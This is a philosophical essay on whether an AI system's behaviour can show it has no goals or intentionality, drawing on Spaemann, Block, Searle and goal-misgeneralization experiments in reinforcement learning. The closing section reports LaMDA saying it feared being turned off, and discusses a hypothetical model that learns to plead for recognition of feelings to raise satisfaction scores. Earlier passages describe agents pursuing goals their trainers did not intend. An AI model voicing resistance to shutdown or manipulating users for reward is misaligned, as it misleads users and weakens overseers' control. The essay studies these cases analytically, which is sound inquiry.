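# Can behaviour show that a learned system has no goals or intentionality?

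## What is denied when a system is said to have no goals

Researchers, philosophers and ordinary users disagree about whether trained AI systems have goals, and about whether their internal states are about anything. People who deny this often argue that a language model (a program that learned from large amounts of text how to produce more of it) does not behave like a creature with wants. Whether behaviour can support such a denial is a question about both minds and evidence. It is also hard to discuss because "it has no goals" can mean several different things.

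Suppose a programmer trains an agent to move around a grid in which one square holds food. Over a thousand steps, the agent wanders across much of the grid but never approaches the food. An observer who has only the record of its moves might conclude that the agent does not want the food, or that it wants nothing at all. She might also reserve judgment, because the agent may not be hungry yet.

*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated agent in an arena of four rooms, each with a small food source in one corner. The agent loses a unit of energy at every step, regains some when it visits a food source, and can move only while it has energy left. It roams through all four rooms, but when its energy runs low it heads for food with little or no variation in its path. A random walker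 in the same arena dies before it has covered much ground. Someone who saw the agent only when it was well fed could easily conclude that it had no interest in food. The agent's policy, its rule for choosing an action in each situation, was calculated rather than learned through training, so this example is similar to the case above but not an instance of it.

### Aboutness and goals

Intentionality is the property of being about or directed at something. A belief can be about the weather, and hunger is directed at food. Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, when he argued that every mental phenomenon has an object, such as what a person affirms, denies or desires. The object need not exist. A person can admire Sherlock Holmes, and an animal can search for food that someone has taken away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* entry warns against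 confusing the word with "intention". Intending to do something is one of many states that have intentionality, along with hoping, fearing and believing.

A goal is something narrower. It is an outcome that a system's behaviour tends to bring about, where the behaviour would change if the outcome, or its value to the system, changed.

A map is about a stretch of land but has no goals. If it shows a bridge where there is none, the map is wrong and the cartographer should fix it; nobody has to build the bridge. Elizabeth Anscombe made the same point in 1957 with a shopping list. A customer fills her bag from the list while a detective following her writes down what she buys. The two lists may match word for word. But if the bag doesn't match the customer's list, the mistake is in the bag, whereas if it doesn't match the detective's list, the mistake is in that list. Philosophers call this a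 difference in direction of fit. Beliefs and maps are supposed to match the world, whereas the world is supposed to change to match desires and goals. The agent in the grid could therefore have an accurate internal record of where the food is without having any goal that involves the food.

Philosophers distinguish the derived intentionality of a map, which is about something only because people use it that way, from the original intentionality of mental states. Daniel Dennett rejects any sharp line between the two, arguing that the original kind is itself derived from natural selection. The distinction matters for language models because their sentences can be about things even if nothing in the models is. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) show how even newly generated text might inherit its meaning from the human text the model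 was trained on, then raise a separate difficulty for the view that all its meaning is derived this way. Someone who says that a language model "means nothing" can therefore accept that its output has meaning and deny only that the model has original intentionality.

### Three denials

The observer at the grid has three claims available, each stronger than the one before:

- The agent does not have the goal of reaching the food.
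- The agent has no goals.
- The agent has no intentionality: nothing in it is about anything or directed at anything.

Evidence that a system lacks one particular goal does little to show that it has no goals at all or that it lacks intentionality. An agent that ignores food may be trying to reach the north wall or to cover as many squares as it can. To show that it has no goals, an observer would also have to rule out goals she hasn't thought of. Even then, the agent might contain something like a map, so she would not have shown that it lacks intentionality.

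This ranking assumes that pursuing an outcome is a way of being directed at something. Biological functions would challenge this assumption only if they counted as goals, since a thing can have a function without intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussing the philosopher Ruth Millikan, gives the example of a heart, which has the function of pumping blood but is not about anything. Such a function is not a goal as defined above, because a heart keeps beating even when this no longer benefits anyone.

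Ordinary words, especially "want", blur these claims. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) holds that AI systems and thermostats clearly have goals and representations in some sense, even if neither has beliefs or desires. Someone who says that a thermostat wants nothing may still agree that it has the goal of keeping a room at twenty degrees, and be denying only that it has a desire, which involves more than having a goal.

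None of the three denials is about consciousness, that is, whether there is anything it is like to be the system. Most philosophers of mind treat intentionality and consciousness as separate problems and do not expect a solution to the first to solve the second. Some do link them, such as Eric Schwitzgebel, who thinks that an entity with no experience could at best be a borderline believer. But one can ask what the grid agent is trying to reach without first deciding whether it feels anything.

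### Denying, withholding and acting

Withholding judgement means making no claim either way. "I have seen no sign that it wants the food" describes the observer's evidence, while "it does not want the food" describes the agent, and people easily move from the first to the second. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe a situation in which only withholding judgement makes sense. A mouse that may or may not be looking for cheese walks around a grid that contains no cheese. Walking at random then looks exactly like pursuing cheese, so the mouse's moves give no evidence about whether it wants cheese.

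People who withhold can still talk about what a system "thinks". In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel suggests the term "belief*" for a state with the right behavioural dispositions, whether or not there is any experience behind them. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, similarly describes the models as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. These terms let people predict what a system will do next without settling whether it has real beliefs, desires or agency.

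The claim that behaviour *licenses* a denial is also ambiguous. It could mean that the behaviour proves the denial, because an agent with the goal could not have behaved that way. It could mean that the behaviour justifies high confidence, so that a reasonable person who knew the record would bet heavily against the goal. Or it could mean that one may act as if the denial were true, whatever one believes.

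Whether someone may act as if a system has no goals depends on how much harm a mistake would do, so high confidence is neither necessary nor always sufficient. A researcher may delete the food from her simulation after a brief look at the agent, because if she is wrong she loses an afternoon. An engineer who is 99 per cent sure that the controller of a chemical plant has no goal that conflicts with its operators' instructions might still be wrong to leave it unsupervised. The German philosopher Robert Spaemann claims that nobody can ever certify the absence of intentionality, which is fairly modest if "certify" means prove, but much more surprising if it means have good grounds for believing.

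### No specification to look up

A thermostat's purpose can be looked up, because an engineer designed it to hold a temperature and the dial shows which one. A learned system has no such record of its purpose, because its behaviour came from training on data or reward and no programmer wrote it out. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train game-playing agents, the programmer writes a reward, which is a number that scores what the agent does, but no one writes a goal into the agent. A training procedure adjusts the agent's parameters, often millions of them, so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

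The reward used to train a system does not specify which goal the system has learned. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with agents trained on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the only reward is ten points for reaching a coin. During training the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and made its way, past enemies and obstacles, to the end of the level. Someone who had read only the reward function would have expected the agent's goal to be the coin. But on the researchers' interpretation, it would also be wrong to conclude that an agent that ran past the coin had no goal, because it was competently pursuing something else. Randomising the coin's position in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's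 pursuit of the coin. The reward was the same in both conditions, so nobody could have used it to tell the two agents apart.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) keeps the same structure when it rebuilds another of these tasks, a maze in which a mouse looks for cheese. Edits to the maze put the cheese in a random place with some probability and in the top-left corner otherwise, but the true reward is always +1 for collecting it.

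Even a written objective can omit some of what an agent will do. The roaming agent of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues has one objective, to keep the widest possible range of future actions open. That objective does not include food, but the agent still goes to food because it would have no future actions without energy.

### Evidence for a goal, or part of having one

Without a specification, we have only the system's behaviour and whatever goes on inside it, and there are two broad views about how these relate to goals. Realism about goals holds that having a goal depends on what goes on inside the system, so two systems can behave alike and have different goals. Behaviour is then only evidence of a goal, and an agent could have the goal without showing it. Interpretivism holds that having beliefs and goals consists in behaving in ways that are well explained and predicted by attributing them.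 On this view, the pattern of actual and possible behaviour is what having the goal amounts to, so nobody who knew the whole pattern could be wrong about the goal.

Schwitzgebel imagines an entity made of solid balsa wood that would always act and react exactly like a person who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. Such an entity is physically impossible, but an interpretivist would have to say that, if it existed, it would have the belief. (Schwitzgebel's own view is more demanding, since it also counts dispositions to have conscious experiences.) A realist would deny that the wood had the belief. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes one realist position, representationalism, on which having mental states requires internal representations that play the right roles, and leaves open whether language models have anything like enduring goals. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that many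 theories of belief and desire allow that language agents, programs that use a language model to plan and act, can have both. But it adds that psychofunctionalists, who tie mental states to the detailed workings of human psychology, may deny this because the agents' internal workings differ so much from ours.

Interpretivists and realists can respond differently to the same experimental results on belief. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked language models 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases, such as whether a given patient should be tested for kidney disease. From some of a model's answers they inferred a single number, its supposed degree of belief, and used it to predict the other answers. The predictions put the answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time for highly capable models, but did much worse for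 weaker ones. An interpretivist can take the weaker models' scores as grounds for denying that they have beliefs about these cases, whereas a realist would want to know what produced the scores. Smolin and Wilder set this dispute aside and ask only whether talk of belief is useful for prediction.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) similarly adopts Dennett's rule that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. A realist about goals could accept this as a rule of thumb, because it covers only when to ascribe a goal and leaves open what a goal is.

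A realist would like to see evidence closer to that of Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They took a maze network from the project of Langosco and colleagues, trained with the cheese always in the top-right region, and ran it in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. It reached the cheese in roughly 71 per cent of them, so an observer who saw only the other mazes would have denied it a goal that it often pursued. Inside the network, they found eleven channels, out of 128 at one stage, that track the cheese's location. When they replaced the activity in those channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the network's preferred move at the point of choice changed in 40 per cent of mazes, compared with 11 per cent when the replacement activity came from a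 maze with the cheese in the same place.

Denying goals on the strength of behaviour is hard even under interpretivism, which leaves nothing hidden behind the behaviour, because almost any behaviour fits some goal or other. The observer at the grid also has too little evidence, since the pattern that matters to an interpretivist includes what the agent would do in situations that never came up, such as running low on energy, and a thousand steps of wandering do not show that.

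## Spaemann's claim that absence can never be certified

Watching for longer would help the observer at the grid. Spaemann considered a harder case, in which an observer may watch someone act on a purpose and still not recognise it.

In *Personen*, published in English in 2006 as *Persons*, Spaemann (1996) asks what distinguishes "someone" from "something". In the last chapter he argues that all human beings are persons, against philosophers who think that infants and people with severe mental disabilities are not, because they lack capacities such as self-awareness.

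Hanink, in *Some one, from the start*, summarises the chapter's six arguments. The first is that human beings are kin from the outset, whereas chairs only resemble other chairs. The second is that mothers treat a child as someone before it can show that it is, and that children learn to speak only because people speak to them. The third, which Hanink calls the argument from uncertainty, concerns people with profound psychological disabilities, whose intentions others can't make out. The fourth concerns people who cannot even coordinate their movements. Others see them as patients and grieve over what they are losing, which makes sense only if there is still someone there to lose it. The fifth is that there are no potential persons, because only a person can have the potential to reason or to act freely. The sixth is that the demand not to kill someone is unconditional, so it cannot depend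 on the result of a test.

On Hanink's account of the third argument, people usually recognise one another's beliefs and purposes easily when they talk, but become unsure with a profoundly disabled person. Spaemann thinks they should not then assume that the person has no beliefs or purposes, and that in practice they don't, since they look for a therapy.

### A comparative claim and a stronger one

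In his essay *Is Every Human Being a Person?*, Spaemann (1996) writes that people are completely certain of intentional acts whenever they manage to enter into "living communication" with another being. But he writes that they do not have "the same degree of assurance" when they decide that such acts are absent. In the Spanish version, *¿Es todo ser humano una persona?*, he describes this as a well-founded caution against drawing conclusions from silence.

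This claim is comparative, and it is weaker than the claim that absence can never be certified, because someone can have good grounds for a denial without being completely certain of it. A few lines later Spaemann does go further, saying that if people act in a totally irrational way, nobody can know whether they acted intentionally. The stronger claim therefore applies only to those whose behaviour makes no sense to anyone.

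Spaemann also uses "intentional acts" more narrowly than this report uses "intentionality". He distinguishes them from the striving that animals share with humans, such as hunger, which does have intentionality in this report's sense. So finding no intentional acts in an animal would not show that it has no goals.

Step by step, the argument is roughly this:

1. To recognise an act as intentional, an observer has to work out what the agent was trying to do.
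2. She can do so only if she finds some rationality in the act and shares much of the agent's view of the world.
3. When she communicates with another being, she understands what it means, so she can be certain that it performs intentional acts.
4. An agent whose view of the world was completely different from hers could still act intentionally.
5. She could not work out what such an agent was trying to do, so its acts would look to her like movements with no intention behind them.
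6. When she finds no intention, therefore, she cannot tell whether there is none or whether she has failed to recognise one.
7. So she cannot be as certain that intentional acts are absent as she can be that they are present.

Spaemann credits the second step to the American philosopher Donald Davidson. His example for the fourth, in *¿Son todos los hombres personas?*, is a man who waves his arms to push Mars out of its orbit. The gesture is intentional even though it isn't rational. An onlooker who didn't know the plan would see only a man waving his arms.

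The same essay explains why examining the man more closely may not help. If someone says that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, the listener has to think about triangles to understand the sentence, and no examination of the speaker will reveal what it means. Spaemann concludes that we can perceive what someone's words or acts are directed at only by looking in the same direction ourselves.

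The most disputable step is the fourth, that an agent could act intentionally even if its view of the world were entirely foreign to the observer. Davidson leaned against this, writing in 1973 that if we can't interpret a creature as having beliefs that are largely consistent and true by our standards, we have no reason to count it as having beliefs at all. An interpretivist can go further and say that if no interpreter could make sense of a creature, however much she knew about its behaviour, then it has no intentions. A realist, by contrast, can accept Spaemann's step.

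The example of the man who waves at Mars doesn't settle this dispute. He knows that Mars is a planet with an orbit, and his gesture makes sense once he explains it. The example shows only that an intention can be hidden from a particular onlooker, which an interpretivist can accept, not that it could be hidden from everyone.

Even if every step holds, a failed search for intentions may still be some evidence that there are none. Most people who act intentionally make sense to others, so an observer who has tried for a long time to understand someone, and failed, may have some reason to doubt that the person has intentions. The strength of that reason depends on how often she would have succeeded if the intentions were there. The same is true for a doctor whose patient doesn't respond to commands.

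### Being out for something

Spaemann's trust in communication rests on a view about living things. In *Personen* he says that a living thing has an "inside", meaning that it is out for something (*Aussein-auf*). Anselm Ramelow, writing about Spaemann's account of purpose, gives the example of an animal hungry for its prey. The animal's hunger involves an absence, which the prey would fill.

Only something that seeks a result can fail to achieve it. Spaemann says that in physics there are no mistakes except those that physicists make. But a three-legged hare is malformed or injured. Besides being statistically unusual, it fits its surroundings less well, feels worse and is less likely to survive. In his account, food, mates, prey and danger are present to an animal, but survival is a purpose that human observers add when they explain its drives.

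Those observers have no direct way to find out what an animal is out for. According to Spaemann, we can speak about animals only by analogy with our own experience or by analogy with machines. Speech gives people something better to go on, because a speaker anticipates how the hearer will take the words. Spaemann's example is the sentence "I am in pain", which is not a way of carrying on screaming by other means. The speaker has to hold back the scream and describe the pain as an event in the world, in words that someone else can understand. A creature could scream without any idea that someone was listening. On Spaemann's account it could not tell anyone about its pain without such an idea, which helps to explain why he thinks communication brings certainty. (Whether this applies to a language model, which can produce the sentence with no scream to hold back, is a separate matter.)

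An observer can rely only on analogies to judge whether a being that does not speak has purposes. She may see purposes that aren't there if she compares it with herself, or miss real ones if she compares it with a machine.

### Defining pain away

*Is Brain Death the Death of a Human Person?* (Spaemann, 2011) criticises a committee at Harvard Medical School that in 1968 proposed a new definition of death, based on the loss of brain function. Until then, Spaemann says, doctors had used more precise methods to look for the same signs that family members looked for, such as breath and heartbeat. A doctor might notice faint breathing that a relative had missed. In his view, the committee changed what doctors were supposed to look for, and he warns against using measurements in this way.

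Spaemann illustrates the danger with pain. Suppose neurologists discover the processes in the nervous system that underlie pain, and someone then defines pain as those processes. Everyone in whom the instruments failed to find them would be free of pain by definition, including a patient who went on complaining that it hurt. No complaint could count against the definition. Spaemann calls this "immunization by definition". He compares the new definition of death to the work of seventeenth-century followers of Descartes, who carried out horrible experiments on animals and dismissed the animals' expressions of pain as mechanical reactions.

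A reader can accept both this warning and the usual medical view of brain death. The warning does not rule out scientific definitions. Chemists who identify water with H₂O are still talking about the stuff people already called water. They found that it had this structure, and they could have found that it didn't. Researchers could come to trust a brain measurement in a similar way, if it agreed with the reports of people who can say whether they are in pain. Applying it to someone who can't speak would still assume that pain works the same way in that person.

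The same mistake is possible with goals. A researcher might define having a goal as passing a certain test, and then conclude that an agent that failed the test has no goals, when she has shown only that it failed. Interpretivists need not make this mistake, because the pattern of behaviour they have in mind is far wider than any single test.

Spaemann's discussion of death also limits his scepticism about absence. Death is the absence of life, and he thinks people have always been able to recognise it by signs such as the end of breathing and the stiffening of the body, provided they wait a while before the funeral. He therefore accepts that signs can justify the conclusion that something is absent. His doubts concern a living being whose behaviour nobody can interpret.

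### Would a stone be uncertifiable too?

An obvious objection is that Spaemann's reasoning applies equally to a stone, which might have a view of the world so strange that no human could understand what it was trying to do. If this mere possibility is enough to stop us denying that the stone has intentions, then nobody may deny intentions to anything, and the argument gives no reason to treat a silent patient differently from a stone.

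A defender of Spaemann's claim might agree that no one can prove that a stone has no intentions, and add that no one needs to. But critics could then say that no one needs to prove that the patient has none either.

The best reply is that the question of hidden intentions comes up only for a thing that is out for something, and so can already succeed or fail. Nothing can go wrong for a stone. If it splits in half, the result is two stones, not an injured one. The patient is alive, and things can go well or badly for her, which is a positive reason to take the possibility of hidden intentions seriously.

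This reply is good, but it depends on confidently denying that the stone is out for anything. We can deny this because of what we know about stones, not because our attempts to talk to them have failed. So we can at least sometimes know that something has no goals, by knowing enough about the kind of thing it is.

The reply also covers too many cases. Spaemann says that plants, like animals, can fall short of their kind. An oak is alive and does not communicate, yet hardly anyone thinks it an open question whether an oak performs intentional acts. Something more is needed to separate the patient from the oak, and Spaemann's answer is that silence is normal for an oak but a sign of illness in a human being.

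### The healthy stranger

In *Is Every Human Being a Person?* Spaemann describes a case in which he himself would deny personhood. He imagines a being born of human parents that shows no sign of intentionality in anything it does. It seems entirely healthy, moves about normally and has all the instincts it needs to survive without help. He says we would have to regard it as an animal of a previously unknown species, not as a person. In his other essay on the subject, he adds that its health would be precisely the reason for not considering it a person.

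This denial is based on behaviour, and the healthy stranger shows no more sign of intentions than the patient does. But illness could explain why a patient who has intentions shows no sign of them, whereas nothing about the stranger would explain it. A sensible rule for weighing evidence is that a missing sign counts for more when nothing would have prevented it.

But Spaemann's denial that the stranger is a person conflicts with the stronger version of his claim, that we can never know intentions are absent. The stranger, too, might have a view of the world so different from ours that we couldn't recognise its intentions. If that possibility prevents us from knowing that the patient has no intentions, it also prevents us from knowing this about the stranger. Spaemann could still deny that the stranger is a person if he claimed only that we are less sure of absence than of presence.

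The stranger also poses a problem for his criterion of personhood. In the essay he says the only possible criterion is belonging biologically to the human race. (If we discovered another natural species whose adults often had reason and self-consciousness, all its members would be persons too.) In *Personen* he explains that an individual is a person if it belongs to a species whose typical members have the relevant traits, even if it lacks them itself. The stranger has human parents, so descent alone ought to make it a person. Spaemann avoids this result by assigning it to a different species on the basis of its behaviour and health.

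Real patients don't raise this difficulty, because they belong to a species whose adults typically think and talk. Spaemann therefore presumes that a patient has the same nature and that illness obstructs it. An essay published by The President's Council on Bioethics similarly argues that all human beings have natural capacities for thought and choice, even if some can't immediately exercise them.

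Spaemann's presumption in favour of the silent patient therefore rests on kinship. Being unable to certify that she lacks intentionality would only leave an observer undecided. Someone who accepts kinship as the criterion does not need the argument from uncertainty, because the patient is a person whether or not she performs intentional acts. The argument has more force against those who make personhood depend on what a being can do.

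### Singer and Parfit on capacities

The best known of them is the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, whose *Practical Ethics* appeared in 1979. For Singer, a person is a being with properties such as self-awareness and rationality. He argues that if persons have a special claim to life because of these properties, it is favouritism towards our own species to grant that claim to a human being who lacks them and refuse it to an animal that has more of them. He calls this speciesism and compares it to racism. He accepts that, on this view, the life of a week-old baby, who is not rational and self-conscious, is worth less than the life of a pig, a dog or a chimpanzee.

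Many readers find this conclusion appalling, but it is easy to make Singer's position sound cruder than it is. *Is Every Single Human Being a Person?* (Bugajski, 2017) explains that Singer wants everyone to take into account the interests of all beings that can suffer, including those that are not persons. The magazine America describes a letter in which he grants that even the earliest human embryo is alive and a member of our species, but denies that this settles the moral question. Singer can fairly ask why species membership should matter so much in itself. Bugajski doubts that the two sides can find common ground, because Spaemann starts from the premise that every human being is a person and treats it as closed to discussion.

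Spaemann considers the English philosopher Derek Parfit by far the most thorough thinker on the opposing side. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines a machine that records the exact state of a traveller's body and brain and rebuilds the traveller on another planet. If the original is destroyed, it seems natural to say that the traveller has arrived. If the original survives, there are two people with the same memories, and there seems to be no good answer to which one is the traveller. According to Spaemann, Parfit concludes that a person's identity is as vague and conventional as a sports club's. This threatens Spaemann's presumption, which depends on there being someone who has the mental states and who remains when the states can no longer be seen. If a person is only a series of connected states, no such someone exists.

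Spaemann objects that on views of this kind a person who falls asleep stops being a person, since someone in deep sleep is neither self-aware nor rational. He attributes this conclusion to Parfit. But a philosopher who ties personhood to capacities can reject it by using Spaemann's own example of a pianist in a room without a piano. She can truthfully say that she can play, even though she can't use that ability at the moment. Someone asleep likewise keeps the ability to think and plan, whereas a patient with severe brain damage may have lost it.

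This answer is convincing, but it exposes the capacity view to the argument from uncertainty. Someone who hears no music can't tell whether the pianist has lost her skill or merely has no piano. Similarly, a patient may be silent because she can no longer think or because she has no way to express her thoughts. If her status as a person depends on whether she can still think, misjudging that capacity means misjudging whether she is a person.

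Spaemann also has a moral argument for not running this risk. He says respect for persons could not be unconditional if someone first had to judge whether each human being met a disputed set of criteria. That may be a good reason to treat the patient as a person, but it is not evidence that she is thinking.

### Applying the argument to learned systems

None of the seven steps refers to a species, so the same caution applies to trained agents. Someone who watched Langosco and colleagues' agent run past the coin, and looked only for the goal its makers intended, would have been in the same position as the onlooker who sees a man waving his arms and knows nothing about Mars.

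But researchers have ways out of that position that nobody has with a patient. They can run a trained agent through thousands of altered levels and watch what it does in each. They can also change the activity inside its network, as Mini and colleagues did with their maze-solver. Living communication is therefore no longer the only way to discover an unfamiliar goal, and each well-chosen experiment weakens the step from "I found no intention" to "I can't tell whether there is one".

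The presumption in favour of the patient is much harder to transfer to a learned system. When Spaemann says that we speak of animals by analogy with machines, he describes machines as systems only for us. A clock's wheels, for example, belong together, and the clock can run slow, only in relation to what people want from it. If a learned system is a machine in this sense, it has no aims, and the question of hidden intentions doesn't arise, just as it doesn't for a stone. Spaemann could deny it intentionality without looking at its behaviour. Someone who thinks that language models mean nothing can therefore cite him for that conclusion, but not for inferring it from the models' behaviour.

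Spaemann makes the remark about machines in passing and does not argue for it there. It fits a clock better than a learned system. The coin-collecting agent ran competently to the end of the level, which a goal of its own would explain but what people wanted from it does not. Having a goal would not imply that things can go well or badly for the agent, as they can for a hare, so Spaemann could be right that machines are not out for anything even if some machines have goals.

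Kinship has no obvious counterpart for learned systems either. A silent patient belongs to a species with billions of members who talk, and her doctors know roughly what she has lost through illness. The coin experiments suggest that kinship based on shared training would be a poor guide to a system's goals, since agents trained for the same reward can come to pursue different things.

If anything, a working system that shows no sign of goals resembles the healthy stranger more than the patient, because nothing in it appears to be broken. By Spaemann's reasoning, that would favour denying that it has goals. But the comparison holds only if nothing else keeps the signs from appearing, and with a learned system something else might. For example, a developer could train a language model never to mention wants of its own. Its silence would then not be evidence that it wants nothing, even though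 nothing in it was broken.

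## Whether fluent conversation shows intentionality

In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine leaked his conversations with LaMDA, one of the company's language models. LaMDA's replies included the statement that it had a very deep fear of being turned off, which would be exactly like death for it. Lemoine came to believe that the model could feel and needed protection. Google called his claims wholly unfounded and fired him for violating its data security policies. According to Closer to Truth's *Behaviourism's Revenge*, a growing number of users have since said that their AI assistants or companions are conscious or have real feelings.

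Spaemann thinks people become certain of another being's intentional acts by communicating with it, and Lemoine seemed to have done that with LaMDA. Lemoine's claim was about feelings, but the transcript would support a claim about intentionality at least as well, since a fear of being turned off is a fear of something. If the transcript was poor evidence, it matters why, and whether the same fault is a reason to think that LaMDA's words had no intentionality behind them.

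### Copying the signs of a mind

In an essay carried by YFile (2023), the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch approach this question through research on animals. Scientists who want to know whether crabs or octopuses feel pain look for behaviour that pain produces in people. An animal may nurse a wound until it heals, or avoid a place where it was hurt and return to one where it received a painkiller. It may also give up something it values to escape a harmful stimulus, but only once the stimulus becomes severe. Each of these signs makes it more likely that the animal feels pain, and a crab has not learned to show them by studying what humans find convincing.

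A language model learns from text that contains many descriptions of fear, along with evidence about which ones people believe. It can therefore produce a convincing description of fear whether or not it is afraid. Andrews and Birch call this the gaming problem, and it requires no intention to deceive. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that makes pained faces when pressed, so that trainee doctors can learn how hard to press. Engineers modelled these expressions on human ones and programmed the robot to produce them in response to pressure, so its grimace is not evidence that it is in pain.

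An unexpected outburst would not show intentionality either. Andrews and Birch imagine asking a model for a soldering iron advertisement and getting a complaint that it is anxious, miserable and tired of being treated as a tool. People have written many such speeches, and the essay adds another to the text that future models will learn from, so a model could produce one by imitation.

Andrews and Birch define gaming as something that non-sentient systems do, so anyone who says that LaMDA was gaming has already assumed that it felt nothing. Their argument doesn't need that assumption, only the claim that LaMDA, having learned from human text, would have produced the same words whether or not it felt anything.

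They also describe how a system might come to plead for recognition without feeling anything. If its objective were to maximise user satisfaction, it might learn that users who believe it has feelings are more satisfied. But a system that made such pleas when they raised its scores, and dropped them when they didn't, would have a goal. Discovering this pattern would undermine the pleas as evidence of feeling but make them evidence of a goal.

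### What an undercutting reason takes away

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways in which new information can undermine a piece of evidence. Suppose a wall looks red. If the decorator says she painted it white, that is a reason to think the wall is not red. Pollock called this a rebutting reason. If it turns out instead that a red lamp is shining on the wall, its appearance no longer shows that it is red, because a white wall and a red wall would both look red under the lamp. The lamp is an undercutting reason, which removes the support the evidence gave without being evidence for the opposite conclusion.

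Learning how LaMDA came to talk about having fears can cancel the evidence that such talk seemed to provide. Suppose that before the conversations Lemoine thought it 10 per cent likely that LaMDA had fears, and thought a system with fears was fifty times as likely to talk this way as one without. Hearing the talk should then raise his estimate to about 85 per cent. If he now learns that training would make the talk equally likely in both cases, his estimate should return to 10 per cent. He could easily mistake this large drop for evidence that LaMDA has no fears, but he would need some other reason to go below 10 per cent.

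*On Birch's "AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto"* agrees that when people use fallacious reasoning to attribute consciousness to chatbots, it remains entirely open whether chatbots are conscious.

Training may also weaken some kinds of talk as evidence of intentionality more than others. A child learns to say "I'm hungry" by copying other people, but the words are still a sign of hunger because the child comes to use them when it is hungry. Learning words by imitation therefore doesn't settle what goes on in a speaker who uses them. Training greatly weakens the evidence from LaMDA's talk of fear, since a system could presumably learn to predict what frightened people write without being frightened. It weakens the evidence less when a model keeps track, over a long conversation, of who has which key and which door each key opens. Predicting the next sentence of such a conversation may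 well require an internal state that tracks the keys, and such a state looks rather like one that is about them.

### Performances that echo someone else

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives an example that closely fits Pollock's distinction, though Block used it to argue about intelligence, by which he meant the possession of thought or reason. A man called Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. Once we know this, his play is no evidence that he is clever or that he is stupid, since a good player might also copy moves.

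Block then describes a machine that converses on a similar principle. Programmers list every conversation that someone could type in an hour and keep those in which one party's contributions make sense. To keep the character consistent, they might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the interrogator answers, the machine searches for conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would reply sensibly for an hour to anything the interrogator could type.

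He makes two claims about this machine. First, its performance gives no reason to attribute intelligence to it, because the programmers thought of every reply. This is an undercutting reason, as in the case of Jones. Second, knowing how the machine works shows conclusively that it has no intelligence, which is a denial. The denial is reasonable here because the machine contains only the stored conversations and the search. It would not be reasonable for Jones, because we can't learn anything about the rest of his mind from his trick.

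Block's machine is a problem for interpretivists because nothing it says or would say within the hour reveals that it doesn't think. A view that considers only actual and possible conversation therefore seems bound to credit it with thought. *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that this is because of the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. If that is right, the example does not show that anyone has to examine a system's inner processes to tell whether it is intelligent.

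Language models don't work like Block's machine. He discusses an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. If an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, the machine would need about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ stored conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. This doesn't harm Block's argument, which only requires the machine to be logically possible. But a real model couldn't store that many conversations, so to answer questions nobody has asked before, it must work out many of its replies in some more general way. Block also says that if engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it showed would be its own rather than theirs. A model that repeats a pun from its training text is echoing whoever thought of it, but this can't explain a pun that nobody had made before.

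The lookup machine creates a problem for Spaemann's view that communication makes intentional acts certain. If any sensible exchange of words counts as communication, the interrogator communicates with the machine, so communication does not make intentional acts certain. Communication does guarantee them if it requires both parties to mean what they say, but then the interrogator cannot tell from the words alone whether she is communicating. Spaemann speaks of "living" communication, which suggests the second reading. The choice between these readings made little practical difference for most of human history, because only people could keep up a conversation.

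### Searle's denial

The best-known argument against machine understanding is the Chinese room, from *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980). Searle had in mind programs such as one by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, which answered questions about stories. In one story, a man gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, such a program would answer no, although that isn't in the story. Some researchers claimed that these programs literally understood the stories.

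Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to the symbols he receives, and he identifies the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside regard what they pass in as stories and questions and what he passes out as answers. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argues that a computer answering Chinese questions by running the same program has nothing that he lacks in the room, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

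Some critics reply that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and the scraps of paper, understands Chinese. Searle answers that if he memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, the whole system would be inside him and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This doesn't show that the system lacks understanding, because a process inside Searle could have a property that he lacks, just as a man who doesn't weigh 300 grams may contain a heart that does. But he is right that his critics attribute understanding to the system only because it gives the right answers by following a program, and whether that is enough is what is in dispute. Their reply therefore weakens his reason for denying that the system understands, but gives no reason to think that it does.

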